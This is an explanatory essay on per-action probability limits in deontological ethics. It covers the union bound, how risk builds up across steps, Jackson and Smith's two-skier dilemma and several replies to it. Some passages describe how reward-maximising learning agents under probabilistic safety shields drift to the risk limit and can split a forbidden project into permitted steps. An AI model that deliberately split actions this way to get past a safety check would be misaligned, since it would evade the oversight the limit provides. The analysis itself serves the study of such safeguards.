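# Splitting a risky plan into steps that each stay under a probability limit

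## What is a probability limit on single acts, and why would anyone adopt one?

A probability limit on single acts is a rule that forbids an agent from doing anything whose chance of causing a particular bad result is above a fixed number. Such a rule might allow a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a bystander but forbid a one-in-ten chance, however much good the act would otherwise do. Moral philosophers came to the idea because some moral theories need it to handle uncertainty, and engineers and lawmakers use similar rules. A well-known weakness is that an agent can respect the limit in every act and still be almost certain to cause the bad result over a long enough series of acts.

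The philosophical discussion starts from absolute prohibitions, which are moral rules that hold whatever the consequences. In the standard example, Anscombe (1958) argued in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that it is unjust in itself to have a man judicially punished for something he has clearly not done, and that no expected consequences could make it just. She contrasted this with taking someone's property, which she thought circumstances could excuse. For example, a man's claim to his machine may lapse if destroying it in an explosion would divert a flood. When she read the paper to an audience, someone raised the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen-bomb war. Anscombe doubted that giving in to people who made such a demand would avert the war they threatened, and she objected to the assumption that the government had only two options.

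Someone who holds a prohibition of this kind will not punish one innocent person even to prevent the punishment of several others later. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* uses this test to distinguish such prohibitions from a wish for fewer bad acts in the world. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) counts Kant as an absolutist about promise-keeping and, less confidently, Robert Nozick as an absolutist about rights against coercion.

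Anscombe's example is about a man who is plainly innocent, but courts seldom have such certainty. If a judge is, say, 97% sure that the defendant is guilty, it is unclear whether the prohibition rules out convicting him. The same problem arises outside the courtroom. Tarsney imagines someone with tickets to a big game who vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon and cannot reach her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds the case of someone who endangers you and may be either attacking you or unaware of the danger. As Lee-Stronach points out in *Morality, Uncertainty*, being sure about the clear case does not settle the unclear one, so an absolutist has to add something to the prohibition before it can guide anyone who is unsure.

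An act is a violation if the agent in fact does what the rule prohibits, whether or not the agent knows it. In the court example, punishing an innocent person is a violation even if the judge doesn't know the person is innocent. Let p be the probability that a given act is a violation. In Anscombe's clear case, p is 1, or as close to 1 as is possible in practice.

### Three answers

Huemer compares two acts. Act A would certainly do a great deal of good, but it has a probability p of being a violation. Act B would do no good and has no chance of being a violation. Huemer asks for which values of p act A is wrong no matter how much good it would do. He gives three possible answers, which Lee-Stronach also discusses under other names.

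| Huemer's name | Lee-Stronach's name | No amount of good can justify the act when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero risk tolerance | Positive Probability | p is above 0 |
| Maximal risk tolerance | Certainty | p is 1 |
| Risk threshold | Moral Certainty | p is above a limit t, strictly between 0 and 1 |

Lee-Stronach warns that critics of absolutism have considered only a few rules and may have missed others. But if only p, the probability of a violation, varies, it is hard to see what a fourth rule could be. At p = 0 the prohibition gives no reason against the act, and at p = 1 no benefit is enough to justify it. The verdict has to change somewhere in between, and it should change only once, because a higher risk of a violation cannot make an act easier to justify. Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) illustrates this with a driver who wants to take a truck across farmland where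 children play, out of sight from the cab, and accepts that the risk makes this wrong. Months later the children are on holiday and more of them are likely to be in the fields. The driver wonders whether the higher risk might now make the trip permissible, which it obviously does not. So the verdict switches at one point, which is at the very bottom of the scale, at the very top, or in the middle.

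Setting the limit at zero makes almost every act wrong. Nearly any claim about the world has some chance of being true on a person's evidence, including the claim that whatever they are about to do will break a promise they made years ago and have forgotten. Someone who treats promise-keeping as absolute and tolerates no risk therefore has no permissible act left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that sitting still may be safe under some prohibitions, but that a zero limit still plainly demands too much, since it would stop people from driving a friend to the airport.

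Attempts to put zero tolerance into numbers also go badly. If a violation has a value of minus infinity, any act with a nonzero risk of one has an expected value of minus infinity, so an act with a one-in-a-billion risk comes out exactly as bad as deliberate murder. Barrington (2022) concludes in *Deontological decision theory* that if every act carries some risk, all acts have the same expected value, and the agent may as well do any of them. If one instead ranks acts first by their risk of a violation and uses other goods only to break ties, the agent must always choose the act with the smallest risk. Barrington illustrates this with Shelly Kagan's picture of a person huddled in a corner, trying not to breathe too loudly.

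A defender of zero tolerance could narrow the prohibition to cover only intended harm. A military pilot cannot be sure that a bomb will miss every civilian, but he might be sure that he does not mean to hit any, so his risk of breaking the narrower rule could be zero. Huemer raises the possibility of unconscious intentions, which a defender could handle by limiting the rule to conscious ones. The more serious objection is that a judge can be clear about intending to punish a defendant and still not know whether the defendant is innocent, so some probability p of intentionally punishing an innocent person remains. The defender cannot escape this by saying that the judge never intended to punish an innocent person as such. A pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrender could offer the same excuse, since his plan would work equally well if everyone in the city were a soldier.

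Maximal risk tolerance has the opposite problem, because it permits too much. A judge who is 99.9% sure that the defendant is innocent could still convict if enough good would come of it, because 99.9% is not certainty. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes a Bayesian ideal of rationality on which a statement about the world can have a high probability but only truths of logic deserve full belief. Since hardly anything is certain, the prohibition on convicting the innocent would almost never apply.

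Hansson thinks that real people cannot live up to this ideal, and that they have to treat many uncertain beliefs as settled to decide anything. I doubt this makes the certainty-only answer much more useful, judging by Hansson's own example. A man checks a revolver and declares that he knows it is empty, then refuses to let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger.

People give up this kind of provisional certainty when the stakes rise, and the stakes are rarely higher than when an absolute prohibition is at issue.

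### The threshold view

That leaves a limit t somewhere between 0 and 1. When p is above t, the prohibition applies with full force, whatever the benefits. When p is below t, the agent weighs the risk against the good the act would do, so an act under the limit can still be wrong if it achieves too little. This moral theory is called the threshold view. Its rule forbidding any single act whose probability of a violation exceeds t is called a per-action limit. People can also adopt a per-action limit for practical reasons, without believing in absolute prohibitions.

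The main attraction of a probability limit is that it fits the way people already judge risks. *Rights and Risk* (McKerlie 1986) starts from the ordinary thought that some acts are too dangerous to be permissible, while others are fine despite some risk of serious harm. According to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, most people would condemn driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but accept a 1 in 1 billion chance, since otherwise nobody could drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a threshold as the natural suggestion for an absolutist, and as more plausible with a separate limit for each prohibition than with one limit for all. In a courtroom, the limit t works as a standard of proof. If t is 5%, a judge who is 97% sure of guilt may convict, but a judge who thinks the defendant is probably innocent may not, however much the public would gain from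 a conviction.

Huemer favours avoiding the problem by no longer treating the prohibition as absolute. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with some finite weight W, then a violation with probability p can count with weight p × W. For example, if killing an innocent person is justified only when it saves at least 1,000 others, then a 1% risk of killing someone needs a benefit of about ten lives. An absolutist has no finite W to multiply, and so is left with the three answers. Tarsney objects that the weighing approach gives up most of what was distinctive about theories of duty. Tenenbaum also rejects it, but wants moral rules to govern intentional acts directly, usually without numerical probabilities, so a defender of strict duties need not adopt a threshold either.

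### Whose probability?

The probability p is relative to the agent's evidence. In Huemer's example, a man called Chris walks down the hall from his office one night while, improbably, a hungry bear is loose in the building. Chris would stay where he was if he knew about the bear, but he has no hint of it, so it is not unreasonable for him to open the door.

A case from Frank Jackson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why a rule for action should depend on the agent's evidence. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot find out which is which. Prescribing the cure would be best given all the facts, but on her evidence she ought to prescribe A, even though A is certain not to be the best drug. The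 same evidence should determine the probability that is compared with the limit t. Drug B is in fact either harmless or lethal, but if B and C are equally likely to be the lethal drug on Jill's evidence, the probability to compare with t when she considers prescribing B is one half.

A judge can therefore keep to the limit and still send an innocent person to prison, or recklessly break it and happen to convict only the guilty. The probability can also change overnight if a new witness comes forward. A rule based on the facts alone would avoid these oddities, but Tarsney sets it aside because ordinary people could not use it. For example, the ticket-holder cannot act on the advice to go to the game only if there was no promise. A careless judge may also feel surer of guilt than the trial record warrants, but on Huemer's reading that confidence does not lower p, which depends on the evidence.

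### Acts, plans and policies

An act here is one thing an agent does on one occasion, such as convicting today's defendant. A plan is a fixed sequence of acts, such as convicting this defendant today and that one tomorrow. A policy is a rule that determines which act to take in each possible situation, such as convicting whenever the evidence leaves less than a 5% chance of innocence. A judge who adopts this policy does not know in advance how many people will go to prison under it, or who they will be.

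An act, a plan and a policy can each have a probability of violation. For a plan, this is the probability that at least one of its acts is a violation. For a policy, it is the probability of at least one violation among all the acts the agent takes under it, with each possible course of events weighted by its likelihood. A per-action limit applies only to the probability for each single act, given the evidence at the time.

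In Lee-Stronach's example, people can run a risk each week of causing an innocent child to live in torture, for the sake of society's future happiness. Each week's risk is below the limit t, but over enough weeks the cumulative risk exceeds it. Philosophers noticed this pattern decades ago. McKerlie credits David Lewis with the phrase "repeated non-offenses" for a series of risky acts, each below the permitted level, that together put one person at high risk. The general pattern can be called splitting. An agent carries out a plan whose total risk exceeds t through acts that each stay below t, either to get around the limit or because the agent never adds up the risks.

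Two acts can each stay under a probability limit while their combined risk exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 10% and a judge has two defendants, each with a 9% chance of being innocent on the evidence. The limit allows both convictions, since 9% is below 10%. Suppose also that the cases are independent, meaning that news about one defendant would not change the probability for the other. The chance that both are guilty is then 0.91 × 0.91, or about 82.8%, so a judge who convicts both has a 17.2% chance of punishing at least one innocent person. The limit would forbid a single conviction with that much risk. Adding the two risks gives 18%, slightly more than the true figure, which can never exceed the sum. Jackson and Smith's well-known case of two skiers has the same arithmetic.

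## How much risk can build up from steps that each pass?

Suppose the judge now works under a stricter limit, t = 1%, and has 100 defendants instead of two. On the evidence, each defendant has a 0.9% chance of being innocent, so every conviction passes. If the judge convicts all 100, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person is between 0.9% and 90%, depending on how the cases are related. If the cases are independent, it is 59.5%.

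### The most that the risks can add up to

The figure of 90% comes from a theorem called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the cases where both happen twice, so one has to subtract them once, and the amount to subtract is never negative. For a third event C, treat "A or B" as a single event and take the same step again:

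P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A or B) + P(C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of events. The proof assumes nothing about how the events relate, so the chance of at least one violation across 100 convictions at 0.9% each can't exceed 90%. It also can't be below 0.9%, because the first conviction alone carries that much risk.

Engineers use the theorem in the other direction, to divide a total risk among steps. *RECREG* (2026) describes a method that hands control to a safe backup policy when a learning agent's next action looks too dangerous. Its safety proof relies on the union bound. If the risks allotted to the steps add up to no more than ε, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. A per-action limit puts no such condition on the sum. Even an endless run can meet the condition if the allotted risks shrink fast enough. For example, 0.5%,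 0.25%, 0.125% and so on never add up to more than 1%.

### Independent steps

When the cases are independent, the total has an exact formula. Each defendant is guilty with probability 0.991, so the probability that all 100 are guilty is 0.991^100. In general, if each of n independent steps has a probability p of a violation, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.9% and n = 100, the total risk is 59.5%. It passes the 1% limit at the second conviction, when it reaches 1.8%. It passes 50% at the 77th and 99% at the 510th.

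Lowering the risk of each step only delays the buildup. For small p, the total risk of a violation reaches 50% after about 0.69/p steps, so a judge who divides the risk of each conviction by ten can convict about ten times as many people before a violation becomes more likely than not. Huemer imagines a policy of punishing defendants only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of t. If t is 1%, that limit is 1 in 100,000. A million independent convictions, each with that risk, still have a 99.995% chance of including someone innocent.

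The same arithmetic applies to driving. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, estimated from American figures that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips ended in a fatal accident and about 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. They calculated that fifty years of driving at 800 trips a year, or 40,000 trips, carries about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and about a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury, assuming that accidents are independent.

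They then gave one group of volunteers the figures for a single trip and another group the figures for 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 4 of 41 people (about 10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the other group expected to wear one more often. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the numbers, because the single-trip figures came with a statement that seat belts were unnecessary and the 40,000-trip figures with a statement that they were important. But the result fits Slovic and colleagues' explanation that so few people wore belts because drivers think about one trip at a time.

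The 33% figure also depends on assuming independence. If a few reckless drivers cause and suffer many of the accidents, the injuries fall on fewer people, so a smaller share of drivers is ever injured.

### How dependence changes the total

Suppose the judge has film of 111 prisoners in a yard. 110 of them attack a guard and one stands aside, but nobody can tell from the film which one. Each prisoner has a 1 in 111 chance of being innocent, or about 0.9%. If the judge convicts 100 of them, the probability that the innocent prisoner is among them is 100/111, or about 90%. Only one prisoner is innocent, so at most one conviction can be a violation, and the union bound gives the exact probability.

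Now suppose that all the evidence against 100 defendants comes from one informant. There is a 0.9% chance that the informant framed all of them, and otherwise the informant told the truth about all of them. Either every conviction is a violation or none is, so the chance of at least one violation is 0.9% no matter how many of these defendants the judge convicts.

| Convictions | Violations always occur together | Independent | Violations exclude one another |
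| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8.6% | 9% |
| 77 | 0.9% | 50.1% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 59.5% | 90% |

The last two columns are easy to mix up. The union bound is exact when no two violations can occur together. Independent violations with nonzero probabilities sometimes do occur together, so for them the sum is always too high. Priore and Oishi (2023), who use the bound to plan satellite dockings in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems*, mistakenly remark that it is exact only when the constraints are independent.

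In all three kinds of case, the expected number of innocent people punished is 100 × 0.009 = 0.9, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent. The informant's cases carry a small risk of 100 wrongful convictions at once, while the prison yard cases carry a large risk of exactly one. Under a rule about the probability of any violation, the informant's cases are therefore by far the safest, but someone who counted only expected victims would see no difference.

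Tarsney uses this contrast in an argument against absolutism. An agent can save 10,000 innocent people by pressing a button that kills 1,000 others, each of whom has a 1% chance of being innocent. If these chances are independent, the agent has about a 99.996% chance of killing at least one innocent person, and all 1,000 could be innocent. The chances could instead be linked so that exactly ten of the 1,000 are innocent. The expected number of innocent people killed is ten in both cases, and the chance of killing at least one is nearly the same. Tarsney finds it extremely implausible that pressing the button could be permissible when the chances are independent but not when they are linked.

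Dependence also matters because p changes as evidence comes in. Suppose the judge convicts the prisoners from the yard one by one and learns whether each was guilty before convicting the next. After 11 of them turn out to be guilty, 100 remain, and each has a 1% chance of being the innocent one, which just passes. After the 12th turns out to be guilty, 99 remain and the chance is 1 in 99, so a 13th conviction would exceed the limit. The 12 convictions had a total risk of 12/111, or about 10.8%.

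If an agent always learns the outcome of one act before the next, and each act stays within a probability limit t, its total risk over n acts can't exceed 1 − (1 − t)^n, because at each act it has a probability of at least 1 − t of avoiding a violation. For 100 acts under a 1% limit, this maximum is 63.4%. The total can therefore be far above the limit even with perfect information about the past, which courts rarely have.

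### When the limit stops the agent

Each of the judge's convictions is a separate possible violation. Risk can also build up towards a single harm, or be absent until the last step of a plan. A per-action limit works differently in each situation, and its effect also depends on whether agents take their own later acts into account.

If the risks are independent and the agent judges each act by itself, the limit allows every conviction, because the hundredth carries the same 0.9% risk as the first. Huemer asks in passing whether an agent should also count other acts that "one knows will occur". If the judge counts them on the first morning, the total risk is 59.5% if he convicts today's defendant and 59.1% if he acquits, since he will convict the other 99 either way. Both figures are far above the limit, so if the later convictions are already settled, the limit forbids both verdicts and gives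 the judge no guidance. The limit becomes useful again if the judge can still change the later verdicts, but then he is choosing between plans rather than single verdicts.

For an example of risk building up towards a single harm, imagine a thief who takes bolts from a bridge to sell as scrap. Each missing bolt raises the chance that the bridge will later collapse and kill someone by 0.9 percentage points. If r_k is the chance of a collapse after k bolts have gone, then

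(r_1 − 0) + (r_2 − r_1) + … + (r_100 − r_99) = r_100.

Everything on the left except r_100 cancels out, so the increases add up to exactly 90%, with no assumption about independence.

Whether the limit stops the thief depends on which probability we compare with t. If we use the amount each theft adds to the chance of a collapse, all 100 thefts pass. If we use the chance of a collapse given all the bolts missing so far, the second theft fails, because it raises that chance to 1.8%. The running total seems more natural here than in court, because the bolts already gone would help cause the collapse, whereas yesterday's conviction has no effect on whether today's defendant is innocent.

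Counting the thefts expected later puts the total risk above the limit before the thief has touched a bolt, but it doesn't change how much risk each theft adds. If the thief is going to take the other 99 bolts anyway, taking this one raises the risk from 89.1% to 90%, which is still 0.9 points. A rule based on added risk also rewards smaller steps. If removing a large bolt would add 1.8 points and exceed the limit, the thief might be able to loosen it halfway today and take it out tomorrow.

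In Huemer's example of harmless preparation, a bomb disposal expert called Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both will set it off and kill several people. The first cut carries no risk if she stops there. The second is certain to kill, so the limit forbids it without any need to add up the risks of the two steps.

Susan may get a different answer if she takes her own later acts into account. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she will absent-mindedly cut the second wire too. If she counts that chance, the first cut carries a 5% risk and fails a 1% limit, even though it defuses the bomb. If she assumes she will do the safest thing afterwards, the first cut passes.

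The limit prevents a dangerous last step only if the agent still has a safe alternative when it gets there. An agent that checks only for immediate danger may see no harm in lighting a faulty boiler. Once the boiler is lit, leaving it alone, shutting it down and letting off steam may each have more than a 1% chance of killing a bystander.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in software agents that learn by trial and error. They use a filter called a shield, which checks each action before the agent takes it. An action passes if the agent could continue from it in some way that keeps the chance of reaching an unsafe state over a fixed number of steps within a limit. If no action passes, the shield allows the safest one available and any that are nearly as safe.

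The shield therefore calculates the risk of each step as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, which it may not do. To keep the computation manageable, it also ignores any risk the agent has already taken. With a limit of 1%, an agent that could always stop safely could take a 0.9% risk at each of 100 steps, and every step would pass. If the risks were independent, the total risk would be 59.5%, the same as for the judge.

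### Splitting without any wish to evade the limit

A thief who loosens a bolt over two days to stay under the limit is splitting on purpose, but an agent that only wants as much benefit as possible will tend to split too. Under Barrington's theory of Filtered Maximization, agents should discard the acts that fall too far short of their duties and then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. When there is only one possible violation to consider, the filter works as a per-action limit.

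An option can be ruled out if another is at least as good on both benefit and risk and better on one. Among the remaining options, more benefit always comes with more risk, so an agent that picks the most beneficial one under the limit also picks the riskiest of them under the limit. If the agent can adjust the risk finely, for instance by driving slightly faster, it ends up exactly at the limit every time. The same trade-off appears in control engineering, where Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) note in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* that better performance may require running a system closer to its constraints, with a higher risk of violating them.

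Barrington's agent is somewhat more careful than this, because a risk that passes the filter still counts against an act when the agent compares the remaining acts. In one example, a man called Gary is choosing how to drive to work. Killing a person has a value of −10 million, and the filter removes any act with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. Each extra one-in-a-million chance of killing someone then lowers an act's value by 10 units, so Gary would drive faster to save time only as long as each extra one-in-a-million chance gained him more than 10 units of benefit.

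On an ordinary morning, Gary might choose a speed that keeps the risk well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. If he had a very good reason to hurry, he would speed up until the risk reached the limit and the filter stopped him from going faster. So if the value of going faster, minus the expected harm, rises to a single peak, the filter changes his choice only when that peak is beyond the limit, and he then drives at the limit.

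Maximising also leads the agent to break up large projects. Suppose a project is worth 100 units and has a 59.5% chance of a violation if the agent does it in one go. The agent can also do it as 100 independent jobs, each worth one unit with a 0.9% risk. The limit rules out the single act but none of the jobs. The agent doesn't need to notice that the jobs add up to the forbidden project, because each one is the best option it is allowed that day. The learning agent tested by Brorholt and colleagues chooses its moves in a similar way. When the shield blocks its preferred move, it takes the move it rates highest among those still allowed.

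Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an earlier probabilistic shield has no formal guarantee and may violate safety in practice. In their version, the agent maximises its reward subject to a limit on risk over the whole run.

The push towards the limit can greatly increase the total risk. Suppose most of the acts open to an agent carry a risk of 0.01%, but at every step it can also find one that carries the 1% allowed by the limit. An agent that chose typical acts would have about a 1% chance of a violation over 100 independent steps. If the riskier acts always earn more reward, an agent that maximises reward under the same limit would have a 63.4% chance.

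## If each of two acts is permitted, must doing both be permitted?

The objection so far has been that a per-action limit lets too much risk build up. Jackson and Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that the threshold view also has a logical problem, because it can require an agent to do each of two things and also forbid doing both.

### The two skiers

Tarsney retells their example. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten innocent people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He accepts a moral theory on which he ought to kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others if nothing else will save them, but must never kill someone who threatens others innocently. He can't tell whether either skier knows about the avalanche.

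Suppose the limit t is 10%, and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Shooting the first skier carries a risk of violation below the limit, so the marksman may weigh that risk against ten lives, and he ought to shoot. The same reasoning applies to the second skier. But if he shoots both, the chance that at least one is innocent is 17.2%, as it was for the judge with two defendants. That is above the limit, so no number of lives can justify shooting both.

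| Skiers shot | People saved | Chance of killing an innocent skier | What is wrong with the option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | The marksman omits two required acts |
| One | 10 | 9% | The marksman omits one required act |
| Both | 20 | 17.2% | The marksman breaks an absolute prohibition |

Whatever the marksman does is wrong. Jackson and Smith, quoted in Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018), call this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma". In a more familiar dilemma, someone has promised to be in two places at noon and can't keep both promises. The marksman, however, can easily fire both shots, and firing one doesn't weaken the case for firing the other.

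The argument predates the skier example. Huemer finds it in a 1983 article by Eric Von Magnus on rights and risks, and a similar point in a 1999 article by Kenneth Simons on negligence. Huemer prefers to use criminal trials because many absolutists, including Anscombe and Nozick, would not agree that killing an innocent threat is always wrong, while far fewer people dispute the prohibition on punishing the innocent. The judge with two defendants is in nearly the same position as the marksman, except that the threshold view may merely permit each conviction, whereas it requires each shot.

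A defender of the threshold view could say that the limit applies to single acts and that "shooting both skiers" is not a further act on top of the two shots. On this reading the marksman should fire twice, and the contradiction disappears. Jackson and Smith's variant of the case challenges this reply by supposing that the marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet. Firing that bullet is a single act with a 17.2% chance of killing someone innocent, so the limit forbids it. He would then have to use two bullets and could not use one, although the same people would die and the risks would be identical. Tarsney answers that a single bullet can carry out two separate choices, but anyone who counts physical acts cannot give this answer.

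### Why the principle needs "whether or not"

The skier case is a problem for the threshold view only if it is normally permissible to combine permissible acts. This idea is called agglomeration, and its simplest version is false. In Huemer's example, Susan, a bomb disposal expert, may cut either the red wire or the blue wire, but not both.

Huemer therefore uses a more careful principle, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is appropriate for someone to do A whether or not they do B, and to do B whether or not they do A, then it is appropriate for them to do both. "Appropriate" can mean either permissible or the best option available, so the principle covers requirements as well as permissions.

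The "whether or not" clause excludes Susan's case. She may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone, so the principle does not imply that she may cut both. In the skier case, however, shooting the first skier doesn't change the chance that the second is innocent, and it doesn't stop the second avalanche. If the limit applies to each shot separately, each shot is permissible whether or not the marksman fires the other. Two Rights then implies that he may shoot both, while the limit, applied to the pair, implies that he may not.

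Jackson published counterexamples in 1985 to a simpler principle, that if a person ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do both. Huemer notes that these counterexamples do not affect Two Rights.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach derives agglomeration for any number of acts from two assumptions. One is that the features that make each act right or wrong count for the same amount whatever other acts go with it. The other is that describing several acts as one larger act can't change whether they are permissible. A defender of the threshold view has to give up at least one of these. Forbidding the second shot because of the first means rejecting the assumption that the acts count separately, and allowing two bullets but forbidding one means rejecting the assumption about descriptions.

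The same arithmetic causes trouble for theories that give absolute priority to producing something good. Huemer criticizes a view he takes from Derek Parfit, that no quantity of lesser benefits can make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor with $20,000 holds this view with a limit of 10%. Two struggling artists each need $10,000 to keep working, and each has a 9% chance of producing a masterpiece if the donor pays. Each gift alone falls short of 10%, so the money would do more good if given to a charity for the poor. But the two gifts together have a 17.2% chance of producing a masterpiece, which outweighs any amount of poverty relief. The view therefore implies that each gift is a mistake but that making both is the best thing the donor can do, which violates a principle Huemer calls Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right.

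### Hawley's reply

Patrick Hawley replied to Jackson and Smith in *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008). As Lee-Stronach describes it, Hawley's rule has two steps. The agent first discards every option whose probability of a violation is above t, then chooses among the rest, perhaps by picking the one with the highest expected utility.

The marksman can shoot neither skier, only the first, only the second, or both. Hawley's first step rules out shooting both because of the 17.2% risk. Shooting one skier is better than shooting neither, so the marksman should shoot exactly one, which resolves the dilemma. If one avalanche threatens more people than the other, he should stop that one. This result is also consistent with Two Rights, because the second shot is no longer permissible whether or not he fires the first.

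The marksman's case now has the same form as Susan's with her two wires, but the two have little else in common. Susan mustn't cut the second wire because that would set off the bomb. After the marksman has shot one skier, the other is just as likely to be a murderer as before, and ten people are still in the path of the avalanche. Under Hawley's rule, those ten are left to die, although saving them would carry the same risk that the marksman accepted for the first ten.

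Lee-Stronach objects that the rule can remove every option. Thirty patients have the same symptoms, and a doctor must give each of them either drug A or drug B. For each patient, there is a 90% chance that A would cure them and B would harm them, and a 10% chance of the reverse. The doctor accepts an absolute prohibition on harming patients, with a limit as lax as 95%. If everyone gets drug A, the chance that nobody is harmed is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the chance of harming at least one patient is about 96%. Giving anyone drug B raises that chance. Hawley's first step therefore rules out every option, even though giving everyone drug A is obviously right.

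This objection looks repairable. Hawley could let the agent take the least risky option when none passes the limit, much as Brorholt and colleagues' shield does for software agents. The doctor would then give everyone drug A. This change doesn't help in the skiers' case, because safe options exist there and the rule works as intended, so anyone who adopts the revised rule still has to explain to the second group why the marksman stopped after one shot.

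### A limit on the risk to each person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue that the dilemma can be avoided without ruling out either shot. It doesn't arise, they argue, if the prohibition rests on considerations about individual people, such as what each person is entitled to object to.

If the first skier is innocent, he can object to being shot. Given the marksman's evidence, the strength of his objection depends on the 9% chance that he is innocent. He gains no further complaint if the marksman also shoots somebody else. The second skier is in the same position. Nobody bears a 17.2% risk of being wrongly killed, and a pair of skiers is not an extra person who could complain. So the marksman should compare t with the risk to each person, and he may shoot both.

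The number of bullets also no longer matters. One bullet that hits both skiers exposes each of them to the same 9% risk as two separate bullets would, even if the marksman can only hit both or neither. He therefore doesn't have to decide whether pulling the trigger once counts as one act or two.

Criminal courts benefit even more from a limit on the risk to each person, which allows them to operate even though, as Huemer grants, the system in a large society is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year. The risk to any given individual is small, but a limit on the total risk would make such a system very hard to run. Each of the judge's 100 defendants can object to a risk of at most 0.9%, whatever the total.

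The limit never covered the plan's total risk, so an agent who spreads the plan over many people does not evade it. This removes the contradiction, but it also leaves the expected number of violations without a ceiling. If a court punishes a million defendants, each with a 0.9% chance of being innocent, it can expect to punish about 9,000 innocent people while respecting the limit in every case.

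Lee-Stronach points out that the reply depends on the doctor owing each patient a separate duty not to harm that patient. If the doctor instead has a single duty not to harm any patient, whoever it turns out to be, the relevant risk is the chance that somebody comes to harm, which is again the total of 17.2%. A defender of the reply must also deny that groups have rights of their own, or explain why those rights never conflict with the rights of their members. If a family can object to the risk of losing any one of its members, the risks to its members again have to be added together.

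The prison yard case shows how much a limit on the risk to each person can differ from a limit on the total risk. One of the 111 prisoners took no part in the attack on the guard, and each has about a 0.9% chance of being that prisoner. Under a 1% limit per person, the judge may convict all 111, even though doing so would certainly punish an innocent man.

A defender might answer that the judge foresees this result but doesn't aim at it, since he wants to punish only the attackers. But a pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrender could make the same excuse. This defense is more plausible for a court that hears thousands of unrelated cases, and knows from experience that some verdicts will be wrong, than for a judge who signs 111 convictions in one morning.

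In one version of Tarsney's button case, exactly ten of the 1,000 people killed are innocent. A 1% limit on the risk to each person allows the act while the agent doesn't know which ten. If the agent then learns their names, the probability for each of them rises to 100% and the limit forbids the act. Tarsney finds it extremely implausible that someone may kill innocent people to save many others only as long as they avoid finding out who the victims are.

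New information about a person can reasonably change what others may do to that person. If the judge learned which prisoner had stood aside, he could acquit that man and convict the other 110. But the button kills all 1,000 people or none, so learning the names does not help the agent spare anyone. It only turns a permissible act into a forbidden one, even though the act would cause the same deaths and save the same lives. A defender could require agents to find out what they reasonably can, which would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but the odd difference between the two verdicts would remain.

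### Two risks to the same person

One of Huemer's two objections is that the contradiction returns when a single person bears both risks. Suppose a judge tries one man on two unrelated charges, and the man has a 9% chance of being innocent of each. Each conviction stays under a 10% limit. But if the judge convicts on both charges, the man has a 17.2% chance of being punished for something he didn't do, and unlike when the risks fall on different people, he can object to the whole 17.2%.

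Huemer concedes that this may be less troubling than the original problem, because an agent has to consider several risks to one person less often than risks to many people. But repeated risks to one person are common enough outside the courtroom. For example, a factory that exposes a worker to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident each day, independently of other days, exposes him to about a 2.5% chance over a year of 250 working days.

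Whether the per-person limit stops the factory depends on how the limit is worded. Huemer's most natural version applies to one act at a time, and makes an act absolutely wrong if its probability of violating some particular person's rights is greater than t. With t at 1%, each day's work is permitted and the factory can run indefinitely. If the limit instead covers everything the agent does to the same person, the factory has to stop after about 100 days. The defender is then using Hawley's approach for each person, since what the factory may do tomorrow depends on what it has already done.

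That seems easier to defend here than in the case of the skiers. The second skier has no stake in whether the marksman has already fired, but the worker has an obvious stake in the risks he has already borne from the same employer. A theory based on what each person can object to gives us a reason to add up the risks to one person but keep the risks to different people separate.

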